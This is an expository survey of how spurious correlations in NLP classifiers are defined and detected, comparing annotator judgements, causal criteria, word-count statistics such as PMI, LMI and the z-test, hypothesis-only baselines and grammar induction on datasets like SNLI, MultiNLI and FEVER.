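# Finding spurious correlations in language models: attention, dataset statistics and human annotation compared

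## What is a spurious correlation in a text classifier, and who decides?

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or "toxic" or "non-toxic" to an online comment. It learns from labeled examples and picks up whatever tends to accompany a label in them, whether or not it is relevant. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text (a word, a punctuation mark, the length of a sentence) and a label that holds in the data even though the feature does not determine the label. Researchers broadly share this idea but disagree about the exact test, and a method for finding spurious correlations will look good or bad depending on the test used.

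Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews, and the name "Spielberg" pushed its predictions towards "positive". The name and the label often occur together because many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, but naming the director is not praise. If Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier may label negative sentences about it as positive.

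Another example is the word "never" in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "never", "no", "nobody" and "nothing" in a hypothesis are strong signs of a contradiction. These words alone should not determine the answer, because whether a hypothesis is a contradiction depends on the premise. But "never" matters in a way that a director's name does not, because removing it usually changes the meaning of the sentence. The two cases look alike in a table of word counts, and much of the dispute over definitions is about whether they are the same kind of case.

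### Why the usual test misses the problem

Before training, software cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the simplest kind of classifier, every word has one number, its coefficient. The classifier adds up the coefficients of the words in a sentence, and a high total means "positive". Training adjusts the coefficients to make as few errors as possible on labelled examples, the training set. Wang and Culotta's film classifier worked this way, so they could read its coefficients directly. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had high positive coefficients, and so did "animated" and "Spielberg". "Boring" and "failure" had negative coefficients, as did "heavy" and "Seagal", after the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal. "Seagal" even carried more weight than "failure", because training does not distinguish words that express a judgement from names. Neural language models such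 as BERT, from 2018, replace the single number with long lists of numbers that vary with the context, but they are usually still trained only to reduce errors on the labelled examples.

To check the result, developers run the classifier on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training, usually taken from the same collection as the training data. The Stanford corpus SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, holds 570,152 sentence pairs, of which 10,000 serve as the test set. About 2,500 paid workers contributed. Each saw a photo caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The work is tedious, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that people found quick ways to do it. One easy way to write a false caption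 is to negate something. Another is to say that someone is sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping".

The same pool of workers, under the same instructions, wrote the training and test pairs, so a classifier that learns their habits from the training pairs also scores well on the test. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label, and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied sources. The effect does not depend on their choice of classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports 61.6% on SNLI for a small neural model that saw only hypotheses,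 against 89.4% for the same model with both sentences. Accuracy with both sentences does not reveal how many labels a model can predict from the hypothesis alone.

Few examples would expose a classifier's reliance on negation words. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts 1,521 entailments with a negation word in a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 examples, or less than 1%. In a test set with the same mix, a classifier could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

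*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the general problem with pictures of stars and moons. A program can tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position, if stars and moons happen to appear in different places. All three rules work on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. The network in the example had learned position. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, for example with the sizes shuffled, can distinguish between the rules, and somebody must first decide which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues write that this is "in the eye of the beholder".

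Besides sentiment and NLI, this literature often studies toxicity detection, where a wrong rule harms particular people. One of Wang and Culotta's datasets consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Up to ten people rated each comment, and its score is the share who found it rude, disrespectful or otherwise likely to drive others away. Comments that name ethnic groups tend to score high because those groups are often harassed. A classifier that learns this correlation will flag harmless comments that mention them.

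### Three questions about one pattern

The phrase "spurious correlation" covers three questions that are better kept separate: whether the pattern is in the data, whether the trained model uses it, and whether the model should use it.

The word "never" is clearly correlated with contradiction in MultiNLI. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86, so the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for examples with the word as for those without it. If one in three examples without "never" is a contradiction, nearly three in five of those with it are. But, as Ravuru and Srivastava point out, we can't tell from this figure alone whether a BERT model trained on MultiNLI relies on the word. The model may not use a correlation that is present in its training data. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) notes that a language model may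 also acquire correlations during pretraining, when it processes large amounts of unlabelled text. Counts over the labelled dataset may not reveal these.

Whether a classifier should use a correlation is a separate question from whether the correlation exists in the data and whether the classifier uses it. For example, the word "wonderful" is correlated with positive film reviews, and a classifier trained on those reviews surely uses it, but few people would want it to stop doing so.

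In a single sentence, *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025) lists three ways recent work has looked for spurious correlations: model attention, dataset statistics and human-annotated samples. Each addresses a different question. Dataset statistics show which words occur with which labels. Attention weights, the shares that each token's representation takes from other tokens inside a language model, might indicate which words matter to a prediction. Human annotators judge whether a word is a proper reason for the label. None of these methods answers the other two questions. A count can put "Spielberg" and "wonderful" on the same list, and so may a table of attention weights, without showing which word is a proper reason for the label. An annotator who marks "Spielberg" as irrelevant doesn't learn what the model does with it.

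Even careful authors do not always separate the questions of whether a correlation is in the data, whether a model uses it, and whether it is spurious. A spurious correlation that a trained model uses is usually called a "shortcut". Bihani and Rayz, who combine word statistics with a measure of each token's influence on the prediction, count both the exclamation mark and "awesome" in "This is awesome!" as shortcuts. They consider "awesome" more dependable because it is consistently tied to positive sentiment. Their procedure examines the data and the model, but it does not settle whether "awesome" is spurious.

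### Is "amazing" a spurious word?

In statistics, a correlation is traditionally called spurious when it is not causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor caused both variables. Machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that 12 (4%) relied on causality. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), harmful (80) or something a human would not use (53), and a paper could give more than one. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and mostly reflects what developers or users expect. They also point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset,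 so "does not generalise" means little until someone specifies which data the correlation should generalise to, which researchers rarely do.

"Spielberg" is an easy case on most of these counts. The word "amazing" is a better place to see the definitions come apart.

Wang and Culotta have human annotators decide. They define the link between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be "a determining factor" in labelling the sentence. They decline to take part in the philosophical debate about causation. Two annotators classified words by this definition and agreed on 96% of them, with most disagreements caused by slang and abbreviations. Their examples of genuine words include "wonderful" and "masterpiece", and "amazing" would clearly qualify too. The test takes little effort and gives the answer most readers would give. But annotators judge each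 word only once, out of context, and the high agreement comes from sentiment and toxicity tasks, where it is easy to see how a word's meaning relates to the label. It is much less clear how an annotator should classify "never" in NLI, where the word may well determine the label but only together with a premise.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the opposite view of "amazing". Their argument starts from how language works. The meaning of a sentence comes from many parts in combination, and context can turn any part around: "hardly amazing", "an amazing waste of money", the same word in a sarcastic tone. A competent speaker knows this and would not judge a review by one word. So if "amazing" on its own predicts the label, the prediction rests on how often reviewers happen to use the word in one way and not the other. That is a fact about reviewers' habits,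 and a machine that has learned it has not thereby learned to understand reviews. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. Formally, p(y | xᵢ) is uniform for every feature xᵢ, so with two labels each has probability 0.5 whichever word one picks. In such a task *all* correlations between single features and labels are spurious, and they hold that language understanding is a task of this kind. (The definition also yields a significance test for word counts.)

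This sounds extreme, but they qualify it according to purpose. They grant that using "amazing" is useful if the aim is to sort film reviews accurately, but consider it spurious if the aim is to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Much of the disagreement depends on which aim is meant. The competency claim is a reasonable standard for an examination, because an examiner does not want questions that one word gives away, but it would forbid nearly everything a working classifier could use.

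### Eisenstein's reply

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the claim treats all single-word correlations alike. A collection in which both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews might contain the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" preserves the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

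Eisenstein distinguishes two properties. A word is *informative* if seeing it changes the odds of the label, which can be checked by counting. The label is *invariant* to a word if changing that word, with the rest of the sentence held fixed, would not change the label. Establishing invariance requires a view about what causes what, which counting alone can't provide. For Eisenstein, the spurious correlations worth removing are those where a word is informative but the label is invariant to it.

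A toy grammar shows that neither property determines the other. It produces sentences made of a food, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. The food has no effect on the sentiment, but the grammar can pair foods and sentiments unevenly. Suppose that of 100 reviews, 40 praise pizza, 40 criticize sushi, 10 criticize pizza and 10 praise sushi. Reviews that mention "pizza" are then positive 80% of the time, but, as with "Spielberg", swapping the word would not change the sentiment of any review.

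Suppose that one sentence in ten contains a negation, in positive and negative reviews alike. Positive adjectives such as "delicious" then appear in nine-tenths of the positive reviews ("was delicious") and one-tenth of the negative ones ("wasn't delicious"), so they strongly predict the label. This happens because people negate less than half the time, not because anyone is biased. For food, verb phrase and adjective all to be uninformative, foods and sentiments must be paired perfectly evenly, and exactly half of the sentences in both positive and negative reviews must contain a negation. Even then, "delicious" would still matter, because replacing it with "disappointing" would flip the sentiment of any sentence. A richer grammar adds more such conditions, and datasets that meet all of them become extremely rare.

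Eisenstein agrees that context can reverse the meaning of any stretch of text, and that a classifier that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the language and may fail where negation is more common. In his account, a correlation that is spurious in the causal sense is always informative, so counting is a sound way to collect candidates, though some of them will not be spurious. He also admits that his own criterion, invariance, does not cover the case that first made NLP researchers worry about spurious correlations. The negation and the adjective both change the sentiment, so the criterion cannot single out the negation as suspect, although intuitively a "not" should have no sentiment of its own. Someone who knows the task has to make that judgement. His central claim is that no definition of spuriousness means much without such knowledge.

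Eisenstein's position seems more useful for repairing a classifier, because a list that includes every word of praise doesn't show what to fix. Researchers have not settled on one practice, however. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava defined a spurious correlation as any attribute whose presence shifts the probability of a label, which is close to the competency claim, but then set sentiment words aside because these "are what the task measures".

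### Words that are needed but not enough

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that "never" is spurious for a different reason than the director's name, and they use two quantities from the theory of causation to explain the difference.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that contain the word and carry the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the sentence took its place:

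PN = p( label without the word ≠ y | word present, label = y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that lack the word and carry some other label. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label:

PS = p( label with the word = y | word absent, label ≠ y )

A feature's necessity and sufficiency both depend on the sentence, so Joshi and colleagues average them over contexts. "Spielberg" scores low on both. In one NLI example, the premise is that a price differential compounds to a hefty sum, and the hypothesis, "The differential will not grow", contradicts it. If "not" is blanked out, a reader can't tell what the label is, so negation has high necessity. Its sufficiency is low because many sentences with "not" in them don't contradict anything. Joshi and colleagues call features like "Spielberg" irrelevant and features like negation necessary, and they think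 most of the spurious features NLP researchers study are necessary.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that, taken strictly, this comes close to Gardner and colleagues' position that every word is spurious, because some context can override any word, even "amazing". They therefore suggest treating a feature as non-spurious when its spuriousness is low. Unlike the competency claim, their approach measures degrees of spuriousness and adds a second number that distinguishes a name from a negation.

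The distinction has practical consequences, which Joshi and colleagues tested on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with MultiNLI. Their irrelevant feature was an artificial one, a double exclamation mark at the end of the hypothesis. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise; high overlap is associated with entailment. In one experiment they divided the examples by feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained on one group and tested on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for the exclamation marks but a large difference for overlap. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, particularly the entailments, even though overlap and label were unrelated in its training data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the different skills the two groups require,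 such as the vocabulary to see that "the whole week" means "the entire week" and the knowledge of the world to see that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

Another experiment erased each feature from the model's internal representations. Erasing the exclamation marks reduced accuracy only slightly. Erasing overlap reduced it a lot on the examples where overlap suggests the wrong label, which are the ones such a repair should help. Deleting "never" from a model because it appears on a list of spurious words may be the same mistake.

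Necessary features are also harder to test for. One can replace "Spielberg" with another name and see whether the prediction changes. This test doesn't work for "not", because replacing it should change the prediction. The alternative is to keep the feature and change the label, but that requires changing something else in the sentence, which may itself be difficult for the model. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on high-overlap, non-entailment pairs from HANS, a specially built challenge set, and 93.6% on such pairs from MultiNLI's own data. HANS relies heavily on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the gap may have little to do with overlap.

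The drawback of the scheme is that nobody observes PN and PS directly. A language model can propose the substitute words, but a person still has to read the altered sentences and label them.

### Could one simply balance them all away?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that adding or removing examples until no word is informative cannot completely succeed, and that it would be undesirable if it did. This is an obvious remedy if every informative word is a problem.

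Schwartz and Stanovsky's first example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each of the four words occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, then longer phrases. But if every combination is balanced up to the length of the longest document, the dataset contains nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a point in between at which the spurious correlations are gone and the useful ones remain, and whether any procedure could find it. Gururangan and colleagues had already encountered a smaller version of this problem. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly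 in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which gives a model a new clue to the label.

The argument against fully balancing a dataset is that readers need default assumptions. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, such as that people are happy to receive a gift or that the capital of Brazil is Brasília. These assumptions sometimes fail (Brazil had another capital until 1960), but a reader without any would be helpless. Balancing a dataset so that "gift" no longer correlates with "happy" removes a piece of common sense along with the shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models that learn about negation and sarcasm and can decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model a reviewer's remark that "to my great surprise" a film had turned out different from what the writer expected, which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The model classified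 the remark as positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its prediction each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that one sentence proves little about how common this is, but it illustrates a case where abstaining would be better than relying on a default.

They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve performance on new data. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as a link between a profession and a gender, where they want models to have no default even if the link accurately reflects the text people write. This exception rests on a judgement about harm, which can't be derived from word counts or causal diagrams.

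### What each definition would have a method return

Applied to the running examples, the four tests give different verdicts.

| A correlation is spurious if... | "Spielberg" in reviews | "never" in NLI | "amazing" in reviews | What one needs to apply the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people would not call the word a determining factor | spurious | unclear | genuine | annotators |
| the word alone predicts the label | spurious | spurious | spurious | word counts |
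| the word predicts the label, but changing it would not change the label | spurious | not spurious | not spurious | a causal view of the task |
| the word is not sufficient for the label | spurious (irrelevant) | spurious (necessary) | spurious to a degree | altered texts with new labels |

Reported success rates for detection methods are hard to compare without knowing who or what supplied the right answers. If a method returned only "Spielberg" and "amazing" from a set of film reviews, both words would be correct by Gardner and colleagues' definition, but only one would be by Wang and Culotta's. Under the competency claim, a program can produce the full list of spurious words from the dataset alone, and the list will be long. Under Eisenstein's criterion, the words on that list are only candidates, and someone who knows the task must cross out those that do affect the label. Joshi and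 colleagues' scheme requires a ranking with two scores per word, so that a developer can see whether a word is safe to remove.

The four tests all concern the relation between words and labels, and none involves the trained model. A method that uses only the model's internals, such as attention, therefore cannot identify spurious correlations by any of these definitions, though it can find words that the model may be using. For a good film classifier, these words will include "amazing", which is a discovery or a false alarm depending on the user's definition.

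## What can dataset statistics reveal?

A search for suspicious words can begin before anyone trains a model. A program counts how often each word occurs with each label and looks for words associated with one of them. Ranking these words is harder than counting them, because it means comparing rare words that are strongly associated with a label to common words that are only slightly associated with one, and the three usual scores weigh the two differently.

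### Three scores

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often a word w and a label y occur together than chance predicts:

PMI(w, y) = log [ p(w, y) / (p(w) · p(y)) ] = log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

Here p(w, y) is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and p(y | w) is the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label. A PMI of zero means the word's presence doesn't change the probability of the label. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words of SNLI and MultiNLI by this score. Gardner and colleagues point out that if all labels are equally common, p(y) is constant and the ranking depends only on p(y | w). A word that occurs once in the dataset has only one label, so it ranks at the top.

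To stop rare words from ranking too high, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. In a dataset with three labels, a word that appears only once, in a contradiction, then has an adjusted share of 101/301, just over a third. A word that appears 1,784 times, always in contradictions, has an adjusted share of 1,884/2,084, or 90%. The method works, but the choice of 100 has no theoretical basis.

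Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the joint frequency, which favours common words:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) ranked pairs of adjacent words by their association with refuted claims in FEVER, a collection of claims that a system must check against evidence from Wikipedia. "Did not" ranked first, and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in refuted claims. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" came next. The people who built FEVER made false claims by altering true ones, and adding a negation is an easy way to do that. But the top ten also included "to be", which ranked high because it is common, although only half of its occurrences were in refuted claims.

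The third score comes from a significance test that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021. Suppose a word carries no information, so that each of its occurrences has the label with some fixed probability p0, such as 0.5 for two balanced labels. In n occurrences the observed share p̂ will still differ from p0 by luck. The z-statistic measures the difference in units of the typical chance deviation:

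z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Suppose that in a balanced set of positive and negative reviews, word A occurs 20 times, 80% of them in positive reviews, and word B occurs 10,000 times, 55% of them in positive reviews. With natural logarithms, A has a PMI of 0.47 and B a PMI of 0.10, so PMI ranks A first. The z-statistic for A is 0.3/√(0.25/20), or about 2.7, and for B it is 0.05/√(0.25/10,000), or 10, so the z-test ranks B first. LMI also ranks B first, with a score about 70 times that of A.

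A z of 2.7 would be significant at the usual 1% level if only one word had been tested. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and about 280 of them would pass at that level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to a z of about 5. Only B exceeds it. A word with an 80% lean needs about 70 occurrences to reach this threshold, and a word with a 55% lean needs 2,500.

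How much the choice of score matters shows up in SNLI's own word pairs. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes complains that LMI ranks "in the" as the strongest sign of a contradiction, and replaces the joint frequency with the logarithm of the joint count. The table below gives Jaimes's counts for three pairs. (The LMI column uses counts in place of probabilities, which leaves the order unchanged, and the PMI and z columns follow from the counts.)

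| Word pair | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LMI | Log-frequency LMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1,961 | 8.3 | 60 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 3,097 | 7.8 | 68 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |

PMI and the log-frequency version rank "nobody is" first, LMI ranks "in the" first, and the z-test ranks "is sleeping" first. Jaimes treats "in the" as noise, and five of LMI's top fifteen pairs have a share below one half. With the adjusted score, all of the top fifteen have a share of at least 83%, and five contain an explicit negation, compared with one in LMI's list. The adjusted list is therefore better for a person to read. But "in the" isn't statistical noise, since a z of 33 rules out chance. Contradictions contain the phrase slightly more often than expected, and a model could learn that too.

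### More data makes the bias easier to see

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people collect data to show why a larger dataset won't even out an uneven count.

Imagine a pool of reviews in which "amazing" has no connection with the label. A collector draws one. If it contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector throws it back with probability r and draws again. All other reviews stay. Let f be the share of reviews in the pool that contain the word. A draw yields a positive review with the word with probability f/2, and it leads to a throw-back with probability fr/2, after which everything starts over. Hence

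p(word, positive) = f/2 + (fr/2) · p(word, positive) = f / (2 − fr)

The same reasoning gives the probability that the collected review contains the word at all:

p(word) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · p(word) = (2f − fr) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the word's occurrences that are positive, and f drops out:

p(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

Without any bias (r = 0), the share of positive reviews is one half. If the collector always discards the negative reviews (r = 1), the share is 1. With r = 0.2, 80 negative reviews remain for every 100 positive ones, so the share is 100/180, or about 56%.

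This result does not depend on the size of the dataset. A collector who gathers ten times as many reviews in the same way still ends up with 56%. More data doesn't remove the artifact, but it makes the estimate more precise and the artifact easier to detect. Putting the biased share into the z formula gives an expected z of r√n/(2 − r). For r = 0.2, that is about 1.1 after 100 occurrences of the word, passes 5 at roughly 2,000, and reaches 11 at 10,000.

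(The paper's formula for the variance of the observed share contains a stray square. For a share p over n occurrences the variance is p(1 − p)/n, which here comes to (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). The slip affects neither the argument, since the spread shrinks with n in both versions, nor the test, which uses the standard formula.)

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the result, and don't believe that anyone consciously rejects examples. They conclude that adding annotators removes the habits of individuals but leaves the ones that people share. SNLI's instructions are a likely source of shared habits. Gururangan and colleagues reprint the example from the guidelines, in which the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field". The sample true caption is "There are animals outdoors", and the sample caption that might be true is "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".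 In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words with the highest PMI for entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of the neutral label.

### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues removed the punctuation from SNLI, split the text at spaces, and computed z for each of the 28,000 words, with p0 = 1/3 because SNLI has three labels. A very large number of words exceeded the corrected threshold, many more than a list of extreme PMI values would suggest. They included familiar ones such as "nobody", but the two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", and for entailment "there" ranked first and "near" fifth. None of these four words looks suspicious to a reader, but they are so common that a slight association with one label puts them over the threshold. A word that occurs 10,000 times crosses it once a label accounts for about 36% of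 those occurrences, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

The prominence of "to" and "for" fits the purpose clauses. Adding "to catch a stick", for example, turns a caption into something plausible but unproven. The test can therefore detect a writing habit from words that carry almost no meaning on their own, which someone scanning a PMI list for odd words would probably miss.

The z-values may not be exact, because the test treats every occurrence as an independent draw. Some 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses for SNLI's 570,000 pairs, more than 200 each on average. If one worker likes a particular phrase, its occurrences aren't independent, and the test overstates the evidence. This might matter for a word just above the threshold, but it hardly matters for one with a z of 60.

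The number of significant words in a dataset is a misleading measure of its bias because it also depends on the dataset's size. Gardner and colleagues repeated their analysis on a random 24% of SNLI and found far fewer artifacts, although a random sample has the same biases as the whole. A fair comparison therefore uses datasets of the same size. They compared a random sample of SNLI with an equally large subset that other researchers had selected because its examples were ambiguous to a model. The selected subset had many fewer deviations, both mild and extreme, and the amount of data can't explain that difference.

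In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) used the test to audit their own new dataset of about 5,000 statements of everyday cause and effect, which experts had labelled plausible or implausible. About 22% are plausible, so they set p0 to each label's actual share instead of one half. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and they concluded that the set contains relatively few artifacts. This may be true, but the test had little chance of finding more. Because 78% of the statements are implausible, a word that occurred only in implausible ones would have to occur about 75 times to cross the corrected threshold, and few words in a set of this size are that common.

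### Hiding half of the input

A list of words identifies individual clues but doesn't show how well they predict the label together. Even the strongest clues are rare; "nobody is" occurs in about one in a hundred of SNLI's contradictions. Researchers measure the clues' combined predictive power with a partial-input baseline. They train a classifier on only a part of each example that should not be enough to decide the label, then test its accuracy.

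Two groups independently did this for NLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, and obtained the 67% on SNLI from hypotheses alone. Two other types of classifier gave similar results. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, on ten datasets. On six of them, the LSTM did better than always guessing the most common label.

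| Dataset | Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people, on request | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | people, on request | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | a program, from templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | converted from exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | a program; people judged them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | a program that swaps in paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |

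On the other four datasets, the network did no better than guessing. Its gains were largest where people had to write hypotheses for a given label, but it also beat guessing on some datasets built by programs. On SPR, it even beat the best published result from systems that saw both sentences, which was 80.6%.

Poliak and colleagues then looked for why the network succeeded and found a different reason in each of three datasets (SNLI, FN+ and SPR). In SNLI, single words explained much of its success. "Nobody" occurred only in contradictions, and three of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction were forms of "sleep". FN+ had hardly any such words. The program used to create it had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Sentences with bad replacements were also usually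 labelled "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, against 20% of the 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. A word count would have missed this pattern because the errors lie in how the words combine. The baseline detected it, but people had to read 200 sentences to identify it.

In SPR, the clue was knowledge of the world. Some hypotheses state that someone or something was sentient, and the network correctly predicted that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. Poliak and colleagues hesitate to call this a flaw, because a system that understands language should have such knowledge. A high partial-input score can therefore come from legitimate knowledge. Schuster and colleagues tried to separate this knowledge from flaws in the data for FEVER, where a BERT model that saw only the claims reached 61.7%, against 33.3%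 for guessing. They trained a simpler network twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones, which contain no knowledge of the world. The two versions scored 57.3% and 54.1% respectively, so most of the advantage over guessing must come from patterns in the claims themselves.

Not every dataset fails the test. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a successor to FEVER, reports 58% for a claim-only model where guessing gives 56%. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) collected its claims through a game and found no pair of words that strongly predicted the label in both the training and the development data, whereas FEVER has many. (Checking a second sample is a simple protection against flukes.)

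A low score rules out spurious cues only in the part of the input that the model saw. In FEVEROUS, the claims contain few clues to the verdict, but the evidence contains a weak one. The verdict is more often "supported" when an evidence sentence or table comes first on its Wikipedia page. This pattern has a normalised PMI of 0.14, where normalised PMI is PMI divided by −log p(w, y) and runs from −1 to 1. Likewise, a hypothesis-only model can't detect word overlap, the feature that Joshi and colleagues studied, because overlap exists only between two sentences.

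The hypothesis-only score also depends on the model. On SNLI it ranged from 61.6% in Jaimes's study to 69% for the LSTM, so any one score is a lower bound on how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. A model that sees both sentences might compare them to classify pairs that a hypothesis-only model also gets right, so Jaimes's suggestion that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably relies on spurious correlations doesn't follow for such a model. However, accuracy on those pairs isn't evidence that the model compared the sentences. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one as the deliberately biased half of a training method.

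### Patterns larger than a word

Dataset statistics cover only the features that someone thought to count. Words and word pairs are the obvious candidates, but as phrases get longer, there are soon too many of them and each is too rare. Counting phrases also misses relations between two sentences.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, let a program work out the candidates. It first learns a grammar from the texts without looking at the labels. The grammar is a set of rules with probabilities, in which 96 abstract symbols expand into words or into other symbols, and training adjusts the probabilities until the grammar generates the dataset's sentences as well as it can. The program then parses each sentence into its most probable tree and collects all the subtrees, each of which covers a word or a phrase. For each subtree it computes the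 mutual information between the label Y and a variable Z that is 1 if the subtree is present and 0 if it isn't:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) · log [ p(y, z) / (p(y) · p(z)) ]

The sum runs over all labels and both values of Z. It is an average of PMI values weighted by how often each combination occurs, so a rare phrase can't score highly. Finally, the program groups the best subtrees by root symbol and most common label.

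The method is useful because it groups related phrases. In IMDb, a collection of film reviews, one symbol stood for names. Its negative group included Steven Seagal, Uwe Boll and Ed Wood, and 95.5% of the 174 reviews containing a name from this group were negative. The positive group, which included James Stewart and Walter Matthau, covered 751 reviews, of which 88.6% were positive. Many of these names are too rare to stand out individually. Another symbol produced ratings inside the text, such as "4/10", "my grade: d" and "my vote is eight", which a count of exact phrases would count separately. A third produced lengths of time, such as "90 minutes", which negative reviews were almost three times as likely as positive ones to mention.

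For pairs of sentences, Friedman and colleagues used a grammar that generates both sentences together and aligns their parts, so that a single symbol can produce "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis. In SNLI, 91% of the pairs whose subjects were swapped this way were contradictions, as were 93% of those that swapped a verb for an incompatible one, such as "standing" for "sitting". Of the pairs with an added adjective, 72% were neutral. Rules without this alignment matched more examples but predicted the label less well. For example, an aligned rule can match pairs whose subject changes from "man" to the more general "human", such as "A man is walking" and "A human is walking". A rule that only requires "man" somewhere in the premise and "human" somewhere in the hypothesis also matches "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human".

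The time to parse a sentence pair grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so the experiments used only pairs whose lengths multiply to less than 225, for example 14 words by 16. This limit keeps about 80% of SNLI but excludes most tasks with long documents. The grammar also assumes that one tree fits both sentences. That suits captions that paraphrase or contradict each other, but it would suit a claim and a page of evidence much less.

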